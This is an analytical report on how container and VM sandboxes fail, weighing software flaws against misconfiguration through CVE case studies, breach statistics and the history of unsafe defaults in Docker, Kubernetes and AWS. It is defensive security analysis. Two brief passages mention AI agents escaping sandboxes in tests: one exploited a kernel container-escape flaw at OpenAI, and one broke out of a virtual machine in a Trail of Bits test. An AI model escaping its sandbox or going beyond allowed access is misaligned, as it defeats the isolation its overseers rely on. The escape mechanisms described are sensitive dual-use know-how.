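Reeves and colleagues looked for a pattern in earlier runtime flaws by collecting 59 CVE entries, published between January 2016 and March 2021, for 11 runtimes. The entries give only a short description, so the researchers analysed the 28 flaws for which they could find public proof-of-concept code.

Thirteen of the 28 let an attacker run code on the host from inside a container. Six others let someone who already had access to the host become root there, and four gave a container limited control of the host, such as the ability to create network connections. Two came from faulty updates that brought back old flaws. Of the remaining three, one turned off AppArmor, one let an ordinary user in a container become root inside it, and one gave a container access to the host's network.

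Nine exploits covered the 13 escapes because some used several flaws. In all nine, the flaw exposed a host component inside the container. Three involved a mishandled file descriptor, as in the 2019 runc attack. In another three, part of the runtime lacked proper access controls, and in the last three, a host program worked with files that the attacker controlled. Similarly, the later runc flaw from 2024 exposed a host directory, and those from 2025 exposed the kernel's settings.

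The researchers then tested user namespaces, which stopped seven of the nine exploits. The other two worked because a program running as root on the host, where the mapping doesn't apply, relied on something that the attacker could change. The researchers also cite a 2020 survey by the security company Sysdig in which 58% of containers ran as root, so many operators could have benefited from this setting.

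The 46% figure is a share of runtime flaws with public exploit code, not of break-ins, and the study didn't count misconfigurations or kernel bugs. Attackers may have had private exploits for some of the 31 entries the researchers excluded.

### When a flaw looks like a misconfiguration

One exploit in the study used CVE-2020-15257, a flaw in containerd. Containerd accepted commands through a local channel that was open to any container sharing the host's network namespace. An attacker with root in such a container could make containerd start a new container with no restrictions. The attack required both the developers' mistake and the operator's decision to share the host's network. The developers fixed the flaw by moving the channel to an ordinary socket file, which the container couldn't see.

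CVE-2025-9074, which Docker fixed in August 2025, required no such decision. It affected Docker Desktop, the version of Docker that developers install on their own computers. Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, and any container could connect to the Docker service over its internal network without a password, even without access to the Docker socket. On Windows, the container could then have Docker start a new container with the user's files attached, and read or change them.

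An attacker would have sent the same commands to a Docker port that an operator had carelessly left open, but Docker Desktop's users couldn't close the port in this case. The flaw was present whether or not they had turned on Docker's network port, and Docker's optional extra isolation for containers didn't protect against it.

CVE-2025-9074 was a software flaw, and an update fixed it. Under the definitions used here, it wasn't a misconfiguration, because no operator chose to expose the interface, or an insecure default, because there was no safer setting to choose. But an investigator who saw only a container sending commands to an unprotected Docker interface could easily have blamed the user. Counts that infer the cause from the attacker's method will misclassify such cases.

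### Flaws in sandboxes built on virtual machines

The software that connects a virtual machine to its host can have flaws similar to runc's. Docker Sandboxes, a separate Docker product, runs code in virtual machines and shares a working folder with them. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026), code in the sandbox could replace a directory with a link, and the program that shares the folder on Macs could follow that link. The code could then read or change other files on the Mac and possibly run programs there.

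Docker gave this flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported that version 0.42.0 fixed it, along with a second flaw that could expose local sockets outside the shared folder. Nobody had reported attacks using either. The underlying mistake resembled those in runc because a program on the host trusted a path that the confined code could change.

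The vulnerability can also be in the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in the host's Linux kernel that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. These sandboxes run on Firecracker, which depends on that kernel. Reading memory can expose passwords and other customers' data, but does not give an attacker full control of the host. Only laboratory tests showed that the flaw could also let an attacker run code on the host.

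### Which flaws have attackers used?

The evidence of real attacks is much stronger for kernel flaws than for runc flaws. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue when it has evidence that attackers have used it. In 2026 it added at least three kernel flaws that can defeat container isolation.

One of them, called Copy Fail, lets an ordinary user change four bytes at a time in the kernel's temporary copy of a file. The user can become root by altering the copy of a program that runs with root's powers. A public exploit was about ten lines long, according to Particle News' *CISA confirms exploitation of Linux Copy Fail bug*. Microsoft had seen limited use in real attacks and warned that the flaw could also break container isolation.

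CISA added a much older flaw, CVE-2022-0492, on June 2, 2026, according to the security firm Field Effect. The flaw is in the cleanup feature that Wilhelm used. The kernel did not properly check for the capability his technique required, so an attacker could sometimes use the feature without it. Operators who had avoided the misconfiguration could still be exposed if they had not updated the kernel.

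The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* also warns that attackers are exploiting unpatched systems. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reports that the security company Kaspersky had earlier warned of the flaw's use in supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. CISA did not list the flaw until four years after it became public, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue, as with the runc flaws, is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

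CVE-2026-53362 moved from disclosure to known attacks much faster. It is an error in how the kernel splits certain network packets, and it can give an attacker in a container control of the host. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) lists a fix released on July 2, 2026. That month UW–Madison, a US university, told its staff that exploit code was public but no attacks had been reported. Smith, in *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*, reports that CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on August 27 and gave federal agencies three days to act. AI agents had also used it during an internal test at OpenAI, but it's not publicly known who carried out the attacks behind CISA's listing.

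An attacker needs to create a network namespace to exploit the flaw, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 lets ordinary users do this by first creating a user namespace. As a temporary workaround, Red Hat suggested turning off user namespaces on machines that didn't need them. But user namespaces also stopped seven of the nine runtime exploits, and rootless containers can't work without them. An operator who can't update immediately may therefore have to choose between guarding against this flaw and guarding against runtime flaws.

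Sometimes there is no update to install. In September 2026, a researcher's exploit for another kernel flaw, in the code that handles local sockets, became public while Ubuntu 26.04 was still unpatched. The exploit let code in a container become root on the host (The Hacker News, *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape*, 2026).

The KEV entries show that attackers used these three flaws, but not how often they used them to escape from a container. A kernel flaw that lets an attacker escape from a container can usually also give an ordinary user root on a machine with no containers, and CISA lists the flaw whichever way attackers used it. An attacker with a runc exploit has fewer possible targets, which may be one reason reports of runc attacks are scarce.

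## What share of real compromises came from misconfiguration?

Nobody appears to keep a public register of container and virtual machine escapes. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities comes closest, but it lists software flaws rather than break-ins, so an escape through a mounted Docker socket would not appear. Any figure for misconfiguration's share is therefore an estimate from a partial sample, usually collected by a security company for another purpose.

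Most of these samples record initial access, the step that first gets an attacker into the victim's systems. Initial access differs from an isolation failure because an attacker who takes over a website running in a container may never get out of the container. The samples mainly show which weaknesses attackers find and use most often.

### Cloud break-ins in 2025

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) classifies break-ins at Google's cloud customers in the second half of 2025 and compares them with the first half. Chuvakin quotes the main figures from the earlier edition in *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #12 Is Out!*.

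| How the attacker got in | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Exposed control interface | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Other or not stated | 8.8% | 2.5% |

Software flaws were the most common cause of compromise for the first time since Google Cloud began publishing these reports in 2021. Two of the flaws were in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites, and XWiki, a program for shared documents, both of which customers had installed themselves. Google says none of the incidents involved a breach of its core infrastructure, so the rise in compromises through software flaws does not reflect attacks on the hypervisors that separate its customers.

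Google suggests that safer default settings and better protection of credentials may have pushed attackers towards software flaws. Because the shares add up to 100%, a burst of attacks on one popular program also lowers misconfiguration's share, even if operators make just as many mistakes as before.

The samples may also be small. Google gives percentages without incident counts, but the smallest samples that could produce them are 34 incidents for the first half of the year and 81 for the second. If those are the actual sample sizes, software flaws rose from 1 incident in 34 to 36 in 81, which is too large a change to be explained by chance. Misconfiguration fell from 10 in 34 to 17 in 81, which chance could easily explain. Chuvakin quotes a 4.9% decrease between late 2024 and early 2025, so there may still be a real downward trend.

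Google's categories are narrower than the definition of misconfiguration used here. Leaving a control interface open to the internet is a configuration mistake, and adding those cases raises the share for late 2025 from 21% to 26%. Weak and missing credentials are harder to classify. A database with no password is a misconfiguration or an insecure default, while a password that an attacker guesses is a credential problem. If all of these cases are included, the share is 53% for late 2025 and 88% for the first half of the year.

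NSA and CISA also count missing updates as misconfiguration. Google says the attackers mainly used flaws that were already public, so under the NSA and CISA definition, misconfiguration's share of the same late 2025 incidents could approach 98%.

The report's second sample, from the same six months, gave very different results. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that attackers got in through an identity problem in 83% of its cases involving cloud platforms and online software services. The identity problems included phishing (31%), stolen credentials (21%) and access through a compromised supplier (21%). Misconfiguration accounted for 7% of cases and software flaws for 2%.

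The two samples cover different kinds of victim. Mandiant's cases include services such as Salesforce, where the supplier runs the software and the customer has no server to patch or container to misconfigure. Attackers targeted data in 73% of Mandiant's cases. Google's own sample includes many servers that customers run themselves, which criminals can attack automatically and in large numbers. Google's sample is therefore the closer comparison for somebody who runs untrusted code on rented machines, although it records how attackers got in rather than how code escaped from a sandbox.

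Even Mandiant's 7% depends on how its investigators classified the cases. In some of the misconfiguration cases, attackers collected credentials from badly secured interfaces and code repositories. Another investigator could reasonably have classified these as stolen credentials.

### Break-ins of every kind

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses a much larger sample of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, with records from almost a hundred organisations. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials in 13%.

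These percentages can't be used to compare software flaws with misconfiguration, because they leave out breaches that Verizon classes as errors, and misconfiguration is one type of error. Errors of all types, including documents sent to the wrong person and lost items, led to 1,750 breaches, or about 8% of the total. Misconfiguration's share must be smaller still, but much of the reason is that Verizon defines the term narrowly, as putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. If a criminal started a container through an open Docker port, Verizon would probably class the breach as hacking rather than error.

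The 8% may also exclude some thefts. Verizon notes that security researchers find most of the exposed data stores, and that nobody knows how often someone else had already copied the data.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers the company's investigations during 2025, has no category for misconfiguration. Software exploits began 32% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, followed by voice phishing at 11%. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an exploit only if it involves a flaw with a CVE number. If an attacker finds a password in a database left open, Mandiant counts the case under stolen credentials. The 31% and 32% don't independently confirm that software flaws matter more than settings, because neither set of figures compares the two.

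The reports help to divide software flaws into known vulnerabilities and zero-days, though their findings differ. The attackers in Google's report mostly used known flaws. Verizon studied 991 flaws from CISA's catalogue that showed signs of attack over a year and found that attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day. Only 20% of the flaws used this often had entered the public CVE database in 2024 or 2025, and most were old enough for a fix to have been available for years.

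Mandiant's most frequently exploited flaws, by contrast, were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the Mandiant report, says the first attack came on average about seven days before the patch. Verizon's figures cover all attack activity, including failed attempts, while Mandiant investigates intrusions serious enough for a company to call in specialists. Old flaws may be the most common in attacks overall, and new ones in serious intrusions.

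Organisations are often slow to install available updates. Those in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw in CISA's catalogue, and had fully patched only 26% of the catalogued flaws that scanners found in 2025. Google saw criminals using the React flaw about 48 hours after it became public.

### Mining campaigns and decoy systems

Some of the clearest evidence of attacks on open container interfaces comes from cryptocurrency-mining malware such as Kinsing. A single hijacked machine earns little money, so miners need an easy way to hijack many. Interfaces that accept commands from anyone provide one, because the same short request works on every machine that exposes them.

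But miners also exploit software flaws. The criminals who exploited the React flaw within two days were installing XMRig, a common mining program, and others exploited the XWiki flaw for the same purpose in November 2025. Both flaws let an attacker take over large numbers of servers with an automated script, as an open Docker port does. Mining campaigns therefore show that attackers will use either a bad setting or a software flaw if it is common and easy to find.

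A count of incidents also gives every mining infection the same weight as a major theft. Mining is a nuisance for most victims and relatively easy to notice because it uses so much processor time. A sample with many miners is much better evidence of which weaknesses are easy to exploit at scale than of which ones cause the most damage.

Researchers also study these attacks with honeypots, decoy systems left open to the internet to record what attackers do. A decoy with an open Docker port can show how soon attackers find it, which commands they send and whether they try to reach the host. These records are good evidence that a particular mistake is dangerous.

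A honeypot, or decoy system, can't show what share of real compromises misconfiguration causes, because the researcher chooses which weaknesses to offer. If someone sets up ten decoys with open Docker ports and one with an outdated web server, most of the recorded break-ins will probably come through Docker. A decoy also has no employees to phish and no suppliers with access to its data, and it is unlikely to attract an intruder targeting a specific company. Verizon collects honeypot data but keeps it separate from its count of breaches.

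### Taking over virtual machines with stolen credentials

Companies with many virtual machines usually control them from a central management server. VMware's management server, vCenter, manages hosts that run the company's ESXi hypervisor. Anyone with an administrator's login, including an attacker, can use vCenter to create, copy, stop or delete any virtual machine on those hosts.

Mandiant investigated several intrusions of this kind in 2025 by a China-linked group it calls UNC6201. The group installed a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on network devices that couldn't run ordinary security software. It probably captured valid credentials there, and then used them to log in to vCenter and ESXi. From vCenter, the attackers copied virtual machines that held password vaults and the servers that manage employees' accounts. They searched the copies without switching them on, so the security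 software inside never ran.

Criminals use the same position for extortion. They can encrypt the virtual machines' disk files on the host, which disables all the machines at once without the need to break into each one. In two recent cases, Mandiant found that attackers had taken over the accounts that connected a company's backup system to its virtual machines and used those accounts to destroy the backups.

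Configuration can give a stolen login more access. Some companies connect their hypervisors to the directory that manages ordinary employee accounts. An attacker who takes over a privileged account in that directory can join the group that administers the virtual machines. Mandiant recommends a separate directory for these administrators, which would prevent this even after the account was stolen.

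Mandiant also found evidence that some attackers had used software vulnerabilities to install backdoors in the web interface for managing virtual machines. These vulnerabilities let outsiders into the management system, but Mandiant's chapter on virtualisation describes no case in which code inside a virtual machine broke out through one of its virtual devices, as the AI agent did in the Trail of Bits test.

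Stolen management credentials are therefore the better documented route, but Mandiant does not say how many cases involved each route. An escape through the hypervisor might also be harder to detect, because many hypervisors can't run standard detection software and Mandiant finds that companies often leave hypervisor logs out of central monitoring.

Most of these takeovers aren't isolation failures in the sense used here, because the attacker came in from the management side and no confined code escaped. They matter here if code in a virtual machine can connect to the management server and obtain a login, because it could then take control of the host without having to get past the hypervisor's defences.

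### A theft that began with phishing and continued through a privileged container

In 2025 attackers stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency from a company that used Kubernetes. Google Cloud attributes the theft, with moderate confidence, to a North Korean group it calls UNC4899. The case shows that counts of how attackers first got in can miss the step that matters most for isolation.

The attackers pretended to want help with an open-source project and persuaded a developer to download a file. The developer moved the file from a personal device to a work computer and opened it, which ran a malicious program disguised as the standard Kubernetes command-line tool. The attackers could then use the developer's access to reach the company's cloud systems.

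Next, the attackers changed the Kubernetes settings so that new pods would download a backdoor when they started. They also altered part of the company's system for building and releasing software so that it printed service-account tokens in its logs. They used one of these tokens, which had extensive privileges, to enter a pod that managed the cluster's network traffic and was running in privileged mode. They then broke out of the container.

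Google's investigators concluded that the attackers probably didn't need a kernel exploit because the privileged pod and the powerful token were enough. The attackers later found database passwords in another pod's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. They used the database passwords to reset passwords on several customer accounts and withdrew the money.

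A table of initial access methods would list this theft under phishing or social engineering, not misconfiguration, even though the attackers used privileged mode to escape the container. A better configuration might not have kept them out of the company, but without the privileged pod they would have needed another way to reach the host.

### Three rules for counting causes

An investigator can count the causes of such an attack in at least three ways. The first-cause rule counts only the earliest weakness that the attacker used. The necessary-cause rule counts every weakness that, if fixed alone, would have prevented the isolation failure. The any-cause rule counts everything that helped the attacker, including weaknesses that only made the damage worse.

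Verizon reports that credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches and occurred at some stage in 39%. Verizon had begun listing pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to manipulate an employee, as a separate first step. Without that change, the 13% would have been 16%.

No published dataset has enough detail to apply all three rules to isolation failures. The ten incidents below are invented to show how much the choice of rule can change the result.

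| Invented incident | How the attacker got in | How the attacker got past the boundary | Other misconfiguration that made the damage worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open Docker port | The same open port | None |
| 2 | Kubelet that accepts anonymous requests | Privileged pod | None |
| 3 | Known flaw in a website | Container in privileged mode | None |
| 4 | Known flaw in a website | Docker socket mounted in the container | None |
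| 5 | Employee's stolen login | Container in privileged mode | None |
| 6 | Known flaw in a website | Known kernel flaw | No limits on outgoing traffic |
| 7 | Stolen cloud key | The same key, which controlled the virtual machines | Storage folder open to too many accounts |
| 8 | Ordinary customer account at a hosting service | Known runc flaw | None |
| 9 | Ordinary customer account at a hosting service | Zero-day in the hypervisor | None |
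| 10 | Administrator's stolen password | The same password, which controlled the hypervisor | None |

Under the first-cause rule, misconfiguration accounts for only incidents 1 and 2, or 20%. The necessary-cause rule raises the share to 50% by adding incidents 3, 4 and 5, in which proper configuration would have kept the attacker inside the container. The any-cause rule raises it to 70% by also adding incidents 6 and 7, in which a bad setting helped the attacker steal more data but wasn't needed for the isolation failure.

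Software flaws account for five of the ten incidents under all three rules. They are more than twice as common as misconfiguration under the first-cause rule, but less common than misconfiguration under the any-cause rule. In incidents 3 and 4, the flaw was in a website. Only incidents 6, 8 and 9 involved a flaw in the software that enforced the isolation boundary.

The definition of misconfiguration changes the results again:

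| Counting rule | Bad settings only | Bad settings and missing updates |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 20% | 60% |
| Necessary cause | 50% | 70% |
| Any cause | 70% | 80% |

The necessary-cause rule is the most useful for deciding what to fix, since it identifies changes that would have prevented the failure. It is also the hardest to apply, because the investigator has to judge whether the attacker would have found another route if one had been closed, as a skilled attacker might. The first-cause rule needs less judgement, which may be one reason security companies so often publish figures for initial access.

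The percentages under the necessary-cause and any-cause rules can add up to more than 100%, because one incident can have several causes. In the invented set, misconfiguration and software flaws were both necessary in incidents 3 and 4. Subtracting misconfiguration's share from 100% therefore does not give the share due to software flaws.

### Which incidents never reach the samples?

A break-in appears in Verizon's data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, and an organisation that contributes data learns enough about it. Verizon also warns that some types of breach, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented because information about them is easy to obtain. It has expanded its collection of data from public extortion campaigns, in which the criminals announce their victims.

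Careful intruders are more likely to be missing from Mandiant's figures, which are calculated only from cases with a known starting point. Kutscher reports that attackers using BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days in some cases, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. By the time anyone finds such an intruder, the logs showing how they got in are gone. Spies often use zero-days or valid credentials, so the published figures may understate the share of intrusions that began in either way.

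Some misconfiguration probably goes uncounted in other ways. A company that finds a cryptocurrency mining program in a container may delete the container, close the port and never call an investigator. In another 10% of Mandiant's cases, the attacker used access that a different group had already gained. Mandiant lists these as "prior compromise", which doesn't show whether the first group used a bad setting, exploited a software flaw or tricked someone.

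Misconfiguration is also easy to miss when attackers exploit it later in an attack. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that, once inside a network, used badly configured certificate settings to create administrator accounts. Such a case would count as phishing or a software exploit if the attack began that way.

The companies that publish these figures also have commercial interests. Google sells cloud services, and it partly credits its own default settings for the fall in misconfiguration. It also decides which incidents to call misconfiguration by the customer. A supplier and its critics can disagree about whether a customer made a mistake or the product made the mistake too easy, as Amazon and two US senators did over Capital One. The figures aren't necessarily wrong, but an outside researcher with the same records might sort them differently.

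### What can be said about the share?

Misconfiguration, narrowly defined, was the way in for 7% to 29% of break-ins in the 2025 cloud samples. None of the samples shows that it started most break-ins, unless weak credentials or missing updates also count as misconfiguration. Software flaws were the largest category in Google's figures for late 2025. They also led in Verizon's and Mandiant's broader samples, but neither includes a direct comparison with misconfiguration.

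None of these figures shows what share of isolation failures came from misconfiguration. The evidence on those failures comes mostly from individual cases, and it is strongest for attacks that exploited settings or credentials. Kinsing used open Docker interfaces, UNC4899 used a privileged pod and a token with excessive permissions, and UNC6201 used valid logins to control virtual machines. There is much less public evidence of real attackers escaping from containers through runc or kernel flaws.

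The data support only the claim that attackers repeatedly get past isolation boundaries without exploiting any flaw in the isolation software. Misconfiguration and misused credentials may well account for most isolation failures, but nobody has published a sample that could confirm this.

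## Why did container platforms ship with unsafe defaults, and what has changed?

The published counts of misconfiguration don't separate settings an operator chose from settings that came with the product. Docker, Kubernetes and Amazon's cloud have all had unsafe defaults, and their developers have spent years replacing them. A supplier may offer a safer setting long before making it the default for new systems, and running systems usually keep the old setting until somebody changes it.

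### Why the defaults were open

Docker's earliest versions took commands through a network port. *Change daemon to listen on unix socket by default*, the 2013 code change that ended this, shows that only programs on the same machine could reach the port's default address. An installation was therefore open to the internet only if its operator had chosen a different address. But Docker didn't ask local programs for a password, so any of them could control a service that ran as root.

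Version 0.5.2, released on August 8, 2013, made the Docker socket the default instead. The socket already existed as an option, but Docker's developers had let every user on the machine open it because, as they explained in a code comment, the service ran as root and other users had to be able to connect. Version 0.5.2 let only root open it. Five days later, according to Docker's release notes, version 0.5.3 extended access to a "docker" group.

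Amazon made a similar assumption about its metadata service. Version 1 required no password because only programs on the machine could reach it. That restriction offers poor protection if the machine runs customers' code or hosts a website with an SSRF flaw.

Open defaults also make a product easier to try. A new user can get it working with one command, whereas Docker's secure network connection requires setting up certificates first. Once people have written scripts that use the easier method, removing it breaks those scripts.

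### Docker's open port and root service

Since version 20.10, Docker has logged a warning when an operator turns on the network port without a password. In March 2024, Karlsson, a contributor to Docker's documentation, drafted a formal notice about this option. Docker then deprecated it in version 26, which means that a later version may remove it and users should stop relying on it.

Docker has postponed removing the option. In May 2024, its *Deprecated Engine Features* list gave version 27 as the target for removal, which Docker later changed to version 28. In July 2026 Docker still listed the option as deprecated, not removed, and by October 20 it had reached version 29.9.2 (Docker, 2026). According to the same list, from version 27 the service refuses to start if an operator explicitly turns off the encryption checks while accepting remote connections. Docker wrote that sentence when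 version 27 was still the target, so it may describe a plan rather than the software's current behavior.

Rootless mode and user namespaces remain optional, so Docker's service still runs as root by default. Wilhelm's escape from privileged containers relied on the original version of control groups, which Docker will support until May 2029.

### Kubernetes and the meaning of "enabled by default"

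Kubernetes closed some early gaps through the tools that install it. By default, the kubelet accepted anonymous requests and let them do anything, but kubeadm, the project's own installation tool, turns both settings off. Kubeadm also turns on role-based access control, which became stable in 2017 and limits each account to actions an administrator has approved.

Other defaults are still unsafe, including the automatic service-account token in each pod. An option to apply a standard system-call filter to every pod became stable in 2023, but operators have to enable it on each node.

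Operators also need a way to stop people from creating privileged pods. Kubernetes' first tool for this was PodSecurityPolicy, which tied pod rules to user and service accounts. TechTarget's *Kubernetes security reaches maturity milestone with v1.25* reports that this design and the lack of a clear scope hindered the tool. According to the migration guide *Kubernetes Pod Security Standards*, the developers deprecated it in April 2021 and removed it in August 2022.

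Its replacement, Pod Security Admission, checks new pods against one of three levels, called privileged, baseline and restricted. An operator chooses the level by labelling a namespace, which in Kubernetes is a named section of the cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces. In an example from Kubernetes (2022), the cluster refuses to create a pod that requests the SYS_ADMIN capability in a namespace labelled "restricted".

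The privileged level has no restrictions, and it applies wherever the operator has set neither a label nor a cluster-wide default. Adding a label later doesn't remove running pods, but Kubernetes checks them and warns the operator about any that break the new rule.

The change also gave operators more work. According to Google Cloud's *PodSecurityPolicy deprecation*, customers of its managed Kubernetes service had to turn off PodSecurityPolicy before upgrading to version 1.25. Teleport, which makes software for controlling access to servers, told its users to label their namespaces themselves because its installation package could no longer set the security level. A cluster that had relied on PodSecurityPolicy could become less safe after the upgrade if nobody added the labels. Kubernetes' developers were willing to break existing setups to remove a flawed safety feature, but they didn't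 make the baseline level the default at the same time.

Kubernetes has moved more slowly on user namespaces. It announced in April 2025 that version 1.33 had them "enabled by default", but this only means that pods can opt in without the operator first turning on an experimental feature (Kubernetes, 2025). The feature became stable in version 1.36 in April 2026, though each pod's settings must still request it (Kubernetes, 2026).

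Kubernetes 1.37, released in September 2026, turned on support for running the kubelet and other node software without root privileges on the host. Here too, the default only makes the option available. The operator must still create the user namespace outside Kubernetes, for example with rootless Docker, and some network and storage plug-ins may not work with it (Kubernetes, 2026).

Cloud companies that run Kubernetes for their customers have also had open defaults. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), based on thousands of customers of the monitoring company Datadog, found that almost half of Amazon's managed clusters exposed their control interface to the internet, as did 41% of Microsoft's and about two-thirds of Google's. An outsider still needs a valid credential to do much through that interface, but a stolen service-account token is more useful if it can be used from anywhere.

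### Amazon's metadata service since 2019

When Amazon released version 2 of its instance metadata service in November 2019, customers who wanted to make it mandatory had to do so separately for each machine or launch template. In October 2022 Amazon began letting the makers of machine images set the requirement in the image, according to the security blog christophetd.fr, and Amazon has set it in its own Amazon Linux 2023 since March 2023.

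AWS announced in *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) that machines launched through the "Quick Start" option on its website would require version 2 of the metadata service from that November. New machine types would also require it from mid-2024, though customers could turn version 1 back on without restarting the machine. In March 2024, AWS (2024) let customers make version 2 the default for everything they launched in a region.

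None of these steps changed machines that were already running. Amazon also offers a stricter setting that blocks the launch of any new machine that accepts version 1, but it does not affect existing version 1 machines, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*.

Adoption has been slow. Datadog Security Labs estimated that as many as 93% of Amazon's rented machines did not require version 2 in September 2022, almost three years after its release. The share that did require it reached 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that it was about half by 2025 and that older machines lagged behind.

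In the 2024 data, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Most new machines still accepted version 1 because Amazon allows both versions unless the customer or the image's maker has set a requirement.

| Protection | When it became available | Default for new systems? | In force on existing systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
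| Docker: local socket in place of a network port | By August 2013 | Yes, since August 2013 | Yes, but operators can add a network port |
| Docker: rootless mode and user namespaces | Available now | No | Only where operators choose them |
| Kubernetes: limits on privileged pods through Pod Security Admission | Stable in August 2022 | No, the operator must set a level | Running pods produce only a warning |
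| Kubernetes: user namespaces | Stable in April 2026 | No, each pod must request them | Only in pods that request them |
| Amazon: version 2 of the metadata service required | November 2019 | For some launches since 2023 | On about half of machines in 2025 |

### Is an unsafe default the operator's fault?

Suppliers have good reason to avoid changing settings on running systems, because a forced change can cause an immediate outage for a customer who might never have been attacked. Customers who have been through such an outage may also delay later updates, including those that fix software flaws. AWS kept version 1 of its instance metadata service for customers whose tools and scripts used it, and *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* still warns them to check for software that depends on version 1 before requiring version 2.

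This argument is weaker for new systems, which have no old scripts to break unless a customer copies some over. A safer default can also preserve the customer's choice. When the Fedora Project, which makes a version of Linux, decided to require version 2 in its cloud images, it pointed out that the change only switched the default.

Critics reply that customers rarely adopt optional protections. Soon after Amazon released version 2, the security company Appsecco predicted that systems heavily dependent on version 1 probably wouldn't switch. But dependence explains only part of the delay. Datadog found in 2024 that 70% of machines had used only version 2 in the past two weeks, but only 32% required it. Customers could therefore probably have turned version 1 off, without any effect, on more than half of the machines that still accepted it. Two weeks is too short to rule out a monthly script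 that uses version 1, but Amazon counts version 1 requests on each machine and could check a much longer period.

Datadog's figures on cloud storage give some support for changing defaults. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, and the share of its storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in about a year. Amazon had made a similar change in April 2023, but the share of its storage open to the public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. New defaults don't close storage that customers opened earlier, and some storage is public on purpose.

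Customers also tend to keep convenient defaults. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that Microsoft automatically creates long-lived keys for its AI services and that 97% of organisations on its cloud don't change this. Only 17% of organisations on Amazon's equivalent service use such keys. The figures aren't fully comparable, because an organisation can have a key without ever using it.

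The dispute over Capital One was partly about whether Amazon knew enough to act sooner. According to SecureWorld, Amazon wrote to Senator Wyden, "Sometimes humans make mistakes," and promised to scan for customers' misconfigured firewalls. CRN reports that Schmidt also told Wyden that Amazon knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises of its customers. Wyden and Warren argued that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the problem in 2014 and that Amazon had certainly known of it by mid-2018.

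Other evidence supports the senators on this point. In September 2018 the security researcher Scott Piper wrote, in a post that christophetd.fr quotes, that abuse of the metadata service was "becoming a weekly occurrence". Amazon may not have known about Thompson's other victims when Schmidt wrote his letter, but it had been warned about the method.

An operator's share of the blame depends on what the operator did and what alternatives were available. Someone who opens Docker's port to the internet without a password has overridden a safer default that dates from 2013. This is the operator's error, although Docker could have prevented it by removing the option. In early 2019, an Amazon customer could not yet turn on version 2 of the instance metadata service, and Amazon had chosen not to require a password in version 1.

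The hardest case is a customer who started a machine in 2020 and never turned off version 1 of Amazon's instance metadata service. The fix was free, but the customer had to learn about the problem and find every affected machine, while Amazon could have changed the default for all new machines. In 2024, about two-thirds of the machines in Datadog's data still accepted version 1. When a weakness is that common, the supplier's default is a better explanation than customers' carelessness.

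Suppliers could prevent many such cases by changing their products, though people who count them as operator error will tend to recommend more training and audits. But a new default alone would not have protected the 90% of year-old machines that still accepted version 1 in 2024. Their owners had to change the setting, or Amazon had to do it for them and accept that some software would stop working.

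## Why do operators weaken isolation, and how do weak settings accumulate?

Some weak settings are unsafe defaults that nobody chose, but operators also loosen isolation on purpose, usually because a program they need doesn't work within the original limits. The error message may not show which permission is missing, and granting all of them is a quick way to get the program running. Once it runs, nobody has an urgent reason to remove the extra permissions.

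### Work that doesn't fit inside a container

To build a container image, a program runs the steps of a Dockerfile in temporary containers, so it has to create namespaces and mount file systems. Docker's default restrictions prevent a container from doing this. If the build runs in a container, the easy solutions are to mount the Docker socket or run a second copy of Docker in privileged mode, both of which expose the host.

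A rootless builder is a safer choice because it does the same work without root on the host. However, the operator usually has to relax the container's seccomp and AppArmor restrictions so that the builder can create its own namespaces, and build steps that need real root powers fail. Operators can instead start a new virtual machine for each build, which lets developers keep using ordinary Docker. Every build then has to wait for a machine to start, and it can't reuse work from earlier builds unless the operator stores that work elsewhere. Teams that build many times a day will notice the delay, which a mounted socket avoids without causing any trouble until somebody abuses it.

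File-permission errors are more common and look less dangerous. Linux identifies the owner of a file by number, so a container that runs as user 1000 may be unable to write to a shared folder that belongs to user 2000. Running the container as root or letting every user write to the folder often solves the problem, but it is safer to give the folder to a group that the container belongs to. Kubernetes can do this when a pod starts, except for directories mounted from the host. By default it checks every file, which can be slow on a large volume.

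Programs that use a graphics card need access to the device, which privileged mode provides. Card makers supply software that passes only the card and its driver files to the container, but the operator has to install and maintain that software on every machine.

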